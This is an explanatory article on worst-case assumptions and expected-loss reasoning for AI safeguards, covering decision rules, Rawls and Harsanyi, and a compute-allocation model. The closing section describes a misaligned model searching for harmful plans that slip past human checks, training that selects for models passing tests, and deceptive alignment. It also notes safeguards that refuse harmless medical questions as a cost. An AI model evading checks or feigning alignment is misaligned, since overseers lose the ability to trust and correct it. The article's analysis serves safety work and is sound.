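# Worst-case assumptions and empirical estimates in AI safety

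## Worst-case assumptions and best estimates

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether the harm comes from misuse or from behavior the developers did not intend. It often requires practical decisions before the relevant facts are known. For example, a company has to choose safeguards for a newly trained model before anyone knows how much harm the model could do, and a regulator has to write rules for models that do not exist yet.

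A decision that depends on an unknown can use a worst-case assumption or a best estimate. A worst-case assumption treats the unknown as if it had the most harmful value in a stated set of possibilities. A best estimate is the value or probability that the evidence supports most, given with its uncertainty and not deliberately shifted towards caution.

Suppose a developer does not know whether a new model is dangerous. A safeguard would cost 20 units, in money or any measure of harm, and would prevent a loss of 500 of the same units if the model is dangerous. A developer who makes the worst-case assumption treats the model as dangerous, compares 20 with 500 and installs the safeguard. A developer who works from a best estimate first estimates the probability of danger, p. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of p × 500, which is more than 20 whenever p is above 20/500, or 4%. This is the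 threshold probability, above which the safeguard is worth its cost. The two developers act differently only when p is below 4%.

### Worst within a set

A worst case is the worst item on some list, and somebody can always describe something worse. Whoever writes the list therefore determines much of the answer. The list above has two items, a harmless model and a model that causes a loss of 500. If someone adds a loss of 50,000 that the same safeguard would prevent, the threshold for that danger is 0.04%. If someone removes every danger from the list, a worst-case assumption gives no reason to do anything.

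Some fire insurers calculate two worst-case losses for the same building. For the "probable maximum loss", they assume that part of the fire protection works, and for the larger "maximum foreseeable loss", they assume that all of it fails.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power with four other industries to draw lessons for AI. In deterministic safety analysis, nuclear engineers start from an explicit, short list of "design basis accidents", severe failures that they consider credible, such as a sudden breach of the reactor's cooling system. They assume that the single worst failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and check whether the emergency cooling still prevents damage to the core. The plant passes or fails, and nobody has to calculate a probability. In probabilistic safety analysis, engineers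 trace thousands of possible accident sequences to estimate figures such as the yearly probability of a core meltdown. They use best estimates throughout, trying to err in neither direction.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues report that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict this kind of event. Assuming the worst about every accident on a list gives little protection against an accident that isn't on it. Nuclear regulators still require deterministic analysis as a minimum, and the industry now uses probabilistic analysis as well.

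To decide which accidents are "credible", somebody has to judge, at least roughly, how likely they are. Worst-case analysis therefore still depends on probabilities, although nobody has to write them down when drawing up the list of credible accidents.

### Four uses of the assumption

People say "assume the worst" for at least four purposes, and an objection that rules out one use can be irrelevant to another.

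Researchers often use a worst-case assumption to limit what counts as a solution, requiring a method to work even if things are as bad as assumed. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, in which Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for worst-case thinking, gives the example of cryptographers, who look for a way to communicate privately when an eavesdropper reads every message. A cryptographer can happily agree that this is unrealistically pessimistic, because a method that survives a constant eavesdropper will also work when nobody is listening. If no such method exists, the cryptographer has learned that people need some other way to keep their messages from being read. Cryptographers would need to worry only about the objection that the constraint makes the problem impossible.

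In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano looks for methods that would work even in the worst plausible situation. He tells a story in which training a model on human feedback goes wrong, and tests whether it is plausible by filling in the details to see if it still makes sense. He thinks such a failure is pretty likely eventually but "far from certain". One plausible story is still enough for him to conclude that the method does not meet his standard and to look for one that does. Other safety researchers ask for protections that would hold even if a model were working against its developers. Worst-case assumptions do not rule out estimation. ARC, a research organisation that works on aligning powerful AI, hopes to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from the model's structure, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests.

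A bounding calculation, by contrast, uses pessimistic values to show that the harm would stay below some limit even then. It can show that a danger is small enough to leave alone, but not that it is large. Suppose nobody knows p for the new model, but everyone accepts that it is at most 3%. The expected loss is then at most 15 units and the safeguard costs 20, so the developer can conclude that the safeguard isn't worth its cost without knowing the true value of p. If the pessimistic value were 30%, the calculation wouldn't settle the question, because p could be 30%, which would justify the safeguard, or 1%, which wouldn't.

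The worst-case assumption can also serve as a decision rule, which picks an action by looking at bad outcomes and ignoring how probable they are. One such rule, maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, the developer installs the safeguard even if the danger has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest, gives the same answer here.

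Finally, a rule-out standard sets the burden of proof by applying a safeguard unless someone has shown that the danger is absent. Anthropic acted on a standard like this in May 2025, when it put stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model without having established that the model needed them. Unlike under maximin, under a rule-out standard evidence can lift the safeguard. How much the two differ depends on how much proof the standard requires. If the developer must be certain, the safeguard is never removed, and the standard is maximin in practice. If the developer only has to show that p is below 4%, the standard agrees with the threshold, but also keeps the safeguard in place while nobody knows whether p is that low.

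### Pessimism, doubt and the worst outcomes

None of the four uses requires anyone to believe that things will go badly. That belief is a prediction, and it can be a best estimate. A researcher who has looked at the evidence and puts the danger at 90% is not making a worst-case assumption. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate effort on situations in which they do. Someone can choose to concentrate on those situations now and still think them unlikely. If a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, a researcher who adopted it only as a constraint can agree and continue working, while one who predicted it has to defend the probability.

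"Worst-case AI safety" is also the name of a research area. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses it for technical work on preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Here "worst-case" describes the outcomes a person chooses to work on, and they could make that choice while using best estimates for every quantity involved.

The most damaging confusion is between cautious belief and cautious action. A cautious theatre accountant assumes that half the seats will stay empty, while a cautious fire officer assumes a full house. They make opposite assumptions because different mistakes would hurt them.

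The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes two kinds of error in judging a danger. A type I error, here a false alarm, is concluding that an effect exists when it does not. A type II error, here a missed danger, is overlooking an effect that does exist. In science the false alarm is the worse mistake because later work builds on accepted results, so whoever claims a new phenomenon has to prove it. When mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, missing the danger is worse, because taking off with a faulty engine may kill everybody on board, while delaying a flight for a sound one is a nuisance.

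The encyclopedia entry considers a previously untested chemical whose first tests give scientific grounds for suspicion but not proof. A scientist is right to keep the claim "this substance is toxic" out of the textbooks. But an official who finds nothing about the substance there and decides that no protection is needed is making a mistake, because the textbooks leave out the suspected dangers that the official needs to know about. "Nobody has proved that this model is dangerous" has the same weakness as an argument against a safeguard. The statement can be true even when the probability of danger is 10% and the threshold is 4%.

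### False alarms, missed dangers and over-conservatism

The developer's choice has four possible results, which cost the following.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 20 | 20 (false alarm) |
| No safeguard | 500 (missed danger) | 0 |

Suppose a developer has a hundred models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and safeguards on all of them cost 2,000 units. About ten of the models turn out to be dangerous, so the safeguards prevent losses of about 5,000 units. The other ninety safeguards turn out to be unnecessary. Installing a safeguard on any single model is therefore consistent with judging that model to be probably harmless, and the developer should do both.

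Biologists use the same arithmetic to explain why bodies overreact. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so if running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of the responses will be false alarms and that these are normal. The 99% rate applies only to the faintest noise worth running from, and louder noises would produce a smaller share of false alarms. Incomplete protection raises the threshold. A safeguard that prevented only half of the 500-unit loss would have a threshold of 20/250, or 8%.

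*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea in medicine to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis treats the patient if the probability of disease is above a threshold. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. In the same formula, the safeguard has a net benefit of 480 (500 − 20) if the model is dangerous and a harm of 20 if the model is harmless, so B/H is 24 and the threshold is 1/25, or 4%.

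Djulbegovic and colleagues also tested whether doctors behave this way. They gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of two serious illnesses and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose, which is what the model predicts. But a version of the model that included intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the plain formula, even though the materials stated the calculated threshold. The study was small and used hypothetical patients, but it suggests that people who know the right threshold may not act on it.

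Caution is over-conservative when its cost, including any harm it causes, exceeds the expected harm it prevents. If the probability of danger is 1%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 5 units and costs 20, so a developer who installs it is over-conservative by 15 units. Counting the harm the safeguard causes can change whether it is worth installing. Suppose it also blocks legitimate work worth 30 units, for instance by making the model refuse harmless questions from medical researchers. Its full cost is then 50 units, which raises the threshold to 10%. At a 10% probability of danger, the safeguard therefore only breaks even, though it seemed clearly worthwhile before this harm was counted.

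By this definition, a false alarm is not in itself evidence of over-conservatism. The ninety unneeded safeguards in the example were part of a sound policy. Conversely, a developer who installs the safeguard at 1% is over-conservative even if they happen to catch a dangerous model.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

This arithmetic requires a value for p, and there may be no agreed way to estimate it for a new kind of AI system. The word "risk" tends to obscure this difficulty because, in safety engineering, it combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Touzet and colleagues define AI risk the same way. Under this definition, a 10% chance of losing 500 units is a risk of 50.

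Economists often use the word more narrowly, following Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. *Risk and uncertainty*, an essay on whether this dichotomy is false, gives some standard examples: the roll of a fair die and the rate of wrong diagnoses in cancer screening are risks, and the danger from a new type of virus is an uncertainty. The danger from an AI model with abilities that no earlier model had is closer to an uncertainty.

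*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) uses this distinction to criticize the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into levels of risk from minimal to unacceptable. The paper argues that these levels presuppose probabilities, and that it is unclear how anyone would calculate them. On this view, "risk" is the wrong word for some systems because both their harms and the probabilities of those harms are unknown.

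That complaint about the label is fair, but it doesn't make estimates useless. Knight himself observed that people facing a single uncertain case express their opinion as a probability anyway, and that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly any probability outside a textbook is known for certain. Treating a decision as one with known probabilities is therefore a simplification. It is safe for a component with long-term failure data, but much less safe when the probabilities are experts' guesses about a new component.

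Deep uncertainty is a more useful term for the hard cases. It describes a state in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. The term comes from long-range policy analysis, where Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, also apply it when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how to value the outcomes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies the term to AI and argues that regulators must deal with deep uncertainty whether they regulate the development of models or their use.

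Deep uncertainty does not always prevent a decision. If one group of experts puts the probability of danger at 10%, another puts it at 40%, and neither can persuade the other, both should still want the safeguard, because both estimates are above the 4% threshold. If the estimates are 1% and 10% instead, the threshold falls between them, and the developer has to choose without agreement on whether the probability exceeds it.

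## Rules for deciding without reliable probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown or disputed. Some use no probabilities, and one uses a range of them.

Maximin and minimax regret gave the same answer for the 20-unit safeguard, but they can give different answers when the safeguard is expensive. If it costs 300 units and the loss stays at 500, the threshold probability rises to 300/500, or 60%.

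| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 300 | 300 |
| No safeguard | 500 | 0 |

### Four rules on one table

L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s. The options are to keep the safeguard or drop it, and the states are a dangerous model and a harmless one. Each rule gives every option a score, and the developer picks the one with the lowest score.

| Rule | Score of option a | Safeguard | No safeguard | Decision |
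|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | largest L(a, s) over all states s | 300 | 500 | keep |
| Hurwicz's rule | α × largest L(a, s) + (1 − α) × smallest L(a, s) | 300 | 500α | keep if α is above 0.6 |
| Minimax regret | largest value over s of L(a, s) − (smallest loss any option has in s) | 300 | 200 | drop |
| Maxmin expected utility | largest expected loss of a over all probabilities in a set P | 300 | 500 × highest p in P | keep if the highest p is above 60% |

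Maximin goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The rule maximises the minimum payoff or, when outcomes are losses, minimises the largest loss. If a safeguard costs 300 and the worst loss without it is 500, the developer keeps the safeguard. They would also keep it at a cost of 499 and drop it at 501, however likely the danger was.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome, and the best gets 1 − α. Keeping the safeguard scores 300 whatever the weight, and dropping it scores 500α. Lower scores are better here, so the developer drops the safeguard if α is below 0.6. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

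The weight measures the chooser's pessimism, although it looks like a probability and has the same break-even point here. Suppose the safeguard led to a loss of 100 if the model were dangerous and 400 if it were harmless. A chooser with α = 0.8 would then give "dangerous" a weight of 0.8 when judging the option without a safeguard, but 0.2 when judging the safeguard. These weights can't both be the chooser's probability that the same model is dangerous.

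Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss beyond that of the best available choice. Suppose a developer loses 300 by using a safeguard, whether or not the model is dangerous. Without the safeguard, the developer loses 500 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. The maximum regret is 300 with the safeguard and 200 without it, so the developer drops the safeguard. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, groups minimax regret with maximin as a conservative rule. But minimax regret gives a wasted precaution the same weight as a missed danger that causes an equal loss, so it can reject a safeguard.

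With two options and two states, minimax regret always agrees with a calculation that gives each state a 50% chance. Here the expected loss without the safeguard would be 250, which is less than 300. Giving every state the same chance is an old rule called the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it essentially arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no more reason to think them equal than to think anything else. The answer also depends on how the states are counted. If the developer lists "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through accident" separately, there are three states, so danger has a two-thirds chance and the expected loss without the safeguard rises to 333, which justifies the safeguard.

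Adding an option can change the choice under minimax regret, although splitting a state in two does not. Suppose the developer could also cancel the model, with a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and 700 if it is harmless and would have been valuable. The lowest available loss in the dangerous state then falls from 300 to 100, and the largest regret becomes 300 with the safeguard, 400 without it and 700 for cancelling. The developer therefore switches from no safeguard to the safeguard because of an option they do not choose. This cannot happen under maximin, because each option's worst loss is the same regardless of the other options.

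Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, starts from a set of probabilities that the chooser regards as possible. The chooser works out each option's expected loss under the least favourable probability in the set, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. If the probability of danger is at most 30%, the worst expected loss without the safeguard is 150, and the developer drops the safeguard. If the probability may be as high as 70%, the worst expected loss is 350, and the developer keeps it. The lower end of the range makes no difference because the loss with the safeguard is the same in both states.

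The rule becomes the ordinary expected-loss calculation if the set contains a single probability, and maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 100%. Sunstein describes a similar scale, where knowing only that a probability lies between 1% and 99% is close to complete uncertainty, and knowing that it lies between 1.99% and 2% is practically the same as facing a known risk. In the example where the experts could not agree on a probability between 1% and 10%, a developer following the rule uses 10%, and so installs the 20-unit safeguard and rejects the 300-unit one.

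*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for leaning towards the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable because they aren't known precisely. The other is risk avoidance, or giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Evidence affects the two differently. A developer who kept the 300-unit safeguard only because the probability might be 70% should drop it on learning that the probability is 30%, whereas a risk-avoiding developer might still keep it.

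### When Rawls and Gardiner would use maximin

The best-known defence of maximin is in John Rawls's work of political philosophy, *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would choose by maximin and therefore judge a society by how it treats its worst-off members.

Sunstein reports that Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and named three conditions that make it plausible. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options have outcomes that a person could hardly accept. The case for maximin is best when all three conditions hold to a high degree. Sunstein compares such a choice to a bet in which someone can lose but cannot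 win anything they want.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in 2006. In one of his examples, option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, B seems the sensible choice, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner concluded that precautions against the worst case are justified when Rawls's conditions hold. He added the condition that the threat must be "realistic", which excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined.

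The added condition prevents far-fetched disasters from determining every decision, but it is in tension with the lack of probabilities, because calling a threat realistic implies that its probability is not negligible. Gardiner can reply that this judgment requires much less knowledge than a numerical estimate. A doctor can regard a drug interaction as a real possibility without knowing whether its chance is 1% or 20%. But a chooser who can make this judgment still knows something about the probability, and could use that knowledge in applying maxmin expected utility.

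*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. If so, a case that fails Rawls's conditions may still call for another form of caution.

### The conditions applied to advanced AI

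Advanced AI partly meets the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses probabilities of catastrophe from 5% to 90% in an economic model and cites sources for several of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of losing control of AI in a worked example where development runs at full speed. Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys have medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates are for different questions, so they vary partly because of different assumptions about what will happen first. But none of them comes from a record of similar events.

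If the range for the model in the example were 5% to 75%, the 20-unit safeguard would be worth its cost at every value, and the 300-unit safeguard only near the top. Sunstein makes the same kind of calculation for a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake anywhere in that range, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

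The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Society loses little when a company delays one product by a month, but a government that stops the development of advanced AI may give up new medicines and large increases in income. Sunstein warns against precautions that eliminate possible "miracles". A defender of the precaution can answer that a pause only postpones these gains, while extinction would end them for good. That is a fair point about a pause of known length, although the loss would still be large for people who die waiting for a treatment.

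Rawls's condition also requires that the cautious option secure a minimum, and a company that stops alone may not secure one. Gan's model allows the company's progress to slip by at most 12 months, on the assumption that a rival could catch up in about a year. If the rival then builds the same system with weaker protections, the worst case is still possible. An agreement binding every developer would come closer to meeting the condition.

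The condition about outcomes holds for any system that could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, because either would be unacceptable. It does not hold for most AI products. A translation tool's worst realistic error may seriously harm one customer, but the firm can compensate that customer and correct the tool. Releasing the tool therefore doesn't meet the condition, even though releasing a more capable system might.

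Whether the threat is realistic also depends on the system. Survey medians of 5% to 10% are weak evidence about the true probability, but they make it difficult to dismiss catastrophe from future AI as imaginary. They are not evidence about whether a particular model could cause it, so a developer who applies Gardiner's condition to one model needs some account of how that model could do the harm.

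The conditions therefore support maximin best when a precaution sacrifices little compared with the disaster it prevents. The threshold probability is then also low, so an expected-loss calculation usually favours the precaution too. Maximin changes the decision mainly when the precaution sacrifices a lot, and the condition about gains is then more likely to fail.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) raised a similar but more general objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He describes a New Yorker who has two job offers. The job in New York is tedious and badly paid. The one in Chicago is excellent, but taking it requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a dull working life in New York and death on the way to Chicago, so it selects New York however safe the flight and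 however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street.

He attributes the problem to a lack of continuity. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it stays the same. A developer who adopts a 300-unit safeguard against a one-in-a-million danger gives up 300 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.0005. The objection also applies to Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret, since neither uses probabilities. Maxmin expected utility avoids it, because that rule rejects the safeguard if the highest probability in the set is one in a million.

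Rawls and Gardiner can reply that the Chicago job doesn't meet their conditions for using maximin, because the risk of a crash can be estimated from airline accident statistics and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi anticipated this reply. He accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but only where maximising expected utility would give results that are as good or nearly so. Where the two rules differ substantially, he thought maximin was always wrong.

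Gardiner's shooting example supports Harsanyi. Suppose the chooser regards being shot as equivalent to losing a million dollars and can count on option B to pay its $50. An expected-value calculation then also favours option B unless the chance of being shot is below roughly one in 20,000. The chooser can reach that answer without maximin, given some reason to think the chance is not that small. But Harsanyi's argument requires the chooser to have at least a rough probability, and part of the dispute is whether people always have one that should guide action. Sunstein repeats Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who is pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The scientist could give a number, but hardly anyone would act on it.

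In 1974 Rawls offered a different defence, that maximin applies to large social questions and not to small ones such as how a doctor should treat patients. A similar defence might reserve the rule for threats to civilisation. Harsanyi answered that his counterexamples work at any scale. He had described a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. He thought maximin would give the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthier patient would benefit far more. A country dividing medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice. Anyone who makes an exception for civilisation therefore needs a reason other than size. The irreversibility of extinction is a better reason, but an expected-loss calculation can include that too, by counting the lost future as part of the loss.

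Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality, not about a technical point in decision theory. On this reading, Rawls left probabilities out to model ideals such as autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi gave people an equal chance of being anyone to model impersonal concern for all. If so, resolving their dispute would settle little about AI safeguards, because a developer who doesn't know whether a model is dangerous hasn't left probabilities out on purpose and would use a good one if it were available.

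Harsanyi still considered maximin useful as an approximation. He reasoned that if a maximin study of income tax found that the top rate should be 50%, a utilitarian could conclude that it should be no higher. The safeguard example allows a similar inference. If the safeguard imposes a loss of more than 500 units, both maximin and an expected-loss calculation reject it at every probability. Maximin is used here only to set an upper bound, so Harsanyi's objection to it as a decision rule doesn't apply.

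### Precautions with worst cases of their own

Under a precautionary principle, people should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that both acting and not acting carry risks. Banning a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it could have treated. If the principle forbids every step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both banning the drug and approving it.

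Maximin always permits at least one option, because it ranks options by their worst cases. But those worst cases should include harms from the precaution itself. Suppose the 300-unit safeguard might also block work that doctors urgently need during an epidemic, so that its worst case is a loss of 600. Maximin then rejects the safeguard, because the worst-case loss without it is only 500, even if such an epidemic is far less likely than a dangerous model. And if both options could end in extinction, their worst cases are equal and maximin doesn't favor either.

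Gardiner's condition helps if people apply it as strictly to the harms of precautions as to the harms of technology. An epidemic for which doctors need this particular model may not be a realistic threat, and if it isn't, people should exclude it. When both worst cases are realistic, people have to ask which is more likely, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already support eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly probable or because it is so bad that even a small probability justifies the expense. The third involves "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more probable than under a bell curve. Maximin replaces a calculation only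 in the fourth, where nobody can assign probabilities. Even there, Sunstein sees serious difficulties if the precaution imposes high costs, requires giving up large benefits or creates uncertain dangers of its own.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for precautionary principles is a record of early warnings that people ignored until the damage was done. If regulators have usually acted too late, even a crude rule that pushes them to act may improve their decisions. The record is a reason to distrust estimates that tend to understate risk, but correcting that bias might work as well as giving up estimates. The record also comes from cases in which people did too little, so it cannot show how often precautions did more harm than good.

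### Minimax regret and the allocation of computing power

Gan's paper applies minimax regret to a model of one AI company under a regulator. The company initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, which produces stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms the best human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

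The hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened so far, is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk from each month spent at a given level of capability, k is the risk from each step to a higher level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, this probability is 75%, the figure from the AI Futures Project's example.

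The regulator wants more safety research and can take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period, and no stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also keeps the world at each dangerous level for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, this would raise the probability of catastrophe, which is an example of the danger of precautions that Sunstein warned about.

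When the regulator knows how well safety research works, taking resources from customers and raising the safety share to 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety research early, when the knowledge gained protects against nearly all of the danger still to come, lowers it to 51.0%.

Gan then supposes that the regulator has to fix the shares without that knowledge. Safety research might work in any of 13 ways. It might be only a quarter as productive as in the main case, for example, or what it teaches might not carry over fully to stronger models. It might also have spillover, which means that safety work speeds up capability as well. Gan assigns no probabilities to the 13 possibilities. The regulator chooses the shares d that minimise

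the largest value over θ of P(d, θ) − P*(θ),

where θ is one of the possibilities, P(d, θ) is the resulting probability of catastrophe, and P*(θ) is the lowest probability the regulator could have achieved by knowing θ in advance. The chosen shares must respect both limits under all 13 possibilities.

If customers can use the computing power that research frees at the end of the period, the answer is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. In the ten possibilities without spillover, the result of this allocation is within 0.01 percentage points of the result of the best informed choice. The largest regret, 5.9 points, comes from spillover. When safety work also advances capability, a given allocation delays progress less and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could devote more to safety research. Knowing only whether spillover existed would reduce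 the largest regret to zero, while knowing only whether safety research was unproductive would leave it at 5.9 points.

This result depends little on the choice of minimax regret as the decision rule. Without spillover, the same allocations are affordable whatever safety research achieves, and their order from best to worst hardly changes. The same shares are even acceptable under maximin, because in the most dangerous possibility, where the hazard continues after the 18 months, no affordable allocation does noticeably better than the one selected by minimax regret. The regulator can choose without probabilities because nearly every possibility favours the same allocation.

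Regret can be small even when the danger is enormous. In that most dangerous possibility, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% probability of catastrophe but zero regret, because knowing the truth would not have helped. Measuring regret in percentage points also understates differences near certainty. An increase in the probability of catastrophe from 96% to 98% is only two points, but it halves the chance of survival. Gan notes that measuring regret by hazard instead could change the ranking of allocations in the most dangerous cases.

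Who should give up computing power depends on assumptions outside the 13 possibilities. If customers cannot use the computing power freed when research ends, finishing early is worth less to them, and the chosen share for capability research falls from 50% to 41%. The starting shares also matter. In the version with known technology, if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, taking power from research loses less value than taking it from customers, regardless of how much customers can use later. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 as showing that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favour slowing research, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

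The regulator in Gan's model also has no prior over the 13 ways safety research might work, but it still relies on other probabilities. The 75% risk at full speed and the way risk grows with capability are inputs, and Gan describes the results as consequences of those judgments, not as estimates. For known technology, starting from 25% instead of 75% lowers the final risk from 51.0% to 13.8% and does not change who should pay. The answer about funding therefore depends less on the disputed figure, but a government deciding whether 18 months of development is acceptable at all would still need to know which figure was closer to the truth.

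## The reasons for assuming the worst about AI

Maximin and the other decision rules apply to any technology, but safety researchers also have reasons specific to AI for assuming the worst. Buck Shlegeris collected several of them in 2021 in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The reasons rest on different premises, so evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

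### A search for the harmful option

Suppose a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers', can choose among many plans, and one plan in a million is harmful and would get past the people who check. If the model picked plans at random, the chance that at least one of 1,000 picks would be such a plan is about 0.1%. But a capable model with a harmful aim would search for such plans. If searching made each pick 100 times more likely to be one, the chance would rise to about 10%. If it made each pick 10,000 times more likely, the chance would be above 99.99%.

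Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of possible actions would be devastating. Blocking most of the harmful plans may not help much either. If developers block nine of ten such plans, a model choosing actions at random becomes about 90% less likely to pick a harmful one, but a model that could have found any of the ten may find the one that remains. For this reason, some researchers look for protections that would hold even if a model were working against its developers.

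The argument requires that an undetectable harmful plan exists, that the model can find it, and that the model is selecting for harm or for something that leads to harm. Evidence against any of these premises defeats the argument. A model that can only choose among five approved replies may have no harmful plan available, and a weak model may be unable to find one. The premise about selection is harder to settle. If a model's aims match its developers' aims, it isn't searching for harm and is unlikely to choose one of the rare harmful plans. This premise is less disputable for misuse, because criminals do look for weaknesses.

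The same reasoning fails for the process that produces the model. Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it scores better on its task, but it doesn't search for ways to hurt people. If training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous model, that chance stays the same however cunning the model would be. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, whereas the risk from a misaligned model choosing a plan depends on whether a harmful plan exists at all. Shlegeris had been confusing the two until shortly before he wrote his list.

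Developers can unintentionally select models with flaws that their tests miss. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano uses the phrase "grad student descent" for the way researchers keep adjusting their methods until something seems to work. If they stop once the tests look clean, they have selected for models that pass tests. Suppose 50% of the candidate models are sound, 49% have a flaw that the tests catch and 1% have a flaw that the tests miss. About 2% of the models that pass are then flawed. If instead only 1% are sound, 98% have a flaw that the tests catch and 1% have a flaw that the tests miss, then half of the models that pass are flawed. The harm from this selection depends on the ratio of sound models to models with flaws that the tests miss.

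### Most of the possibilities are bad

If most of the models training is likely to produce are dangerous, a developer will probably get a dangerous one even if nothing is searching for a harmful model. Shlegeris finds this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which claims that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' aims during training but does not. Shlegeris points out that if half the models training might find were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving.

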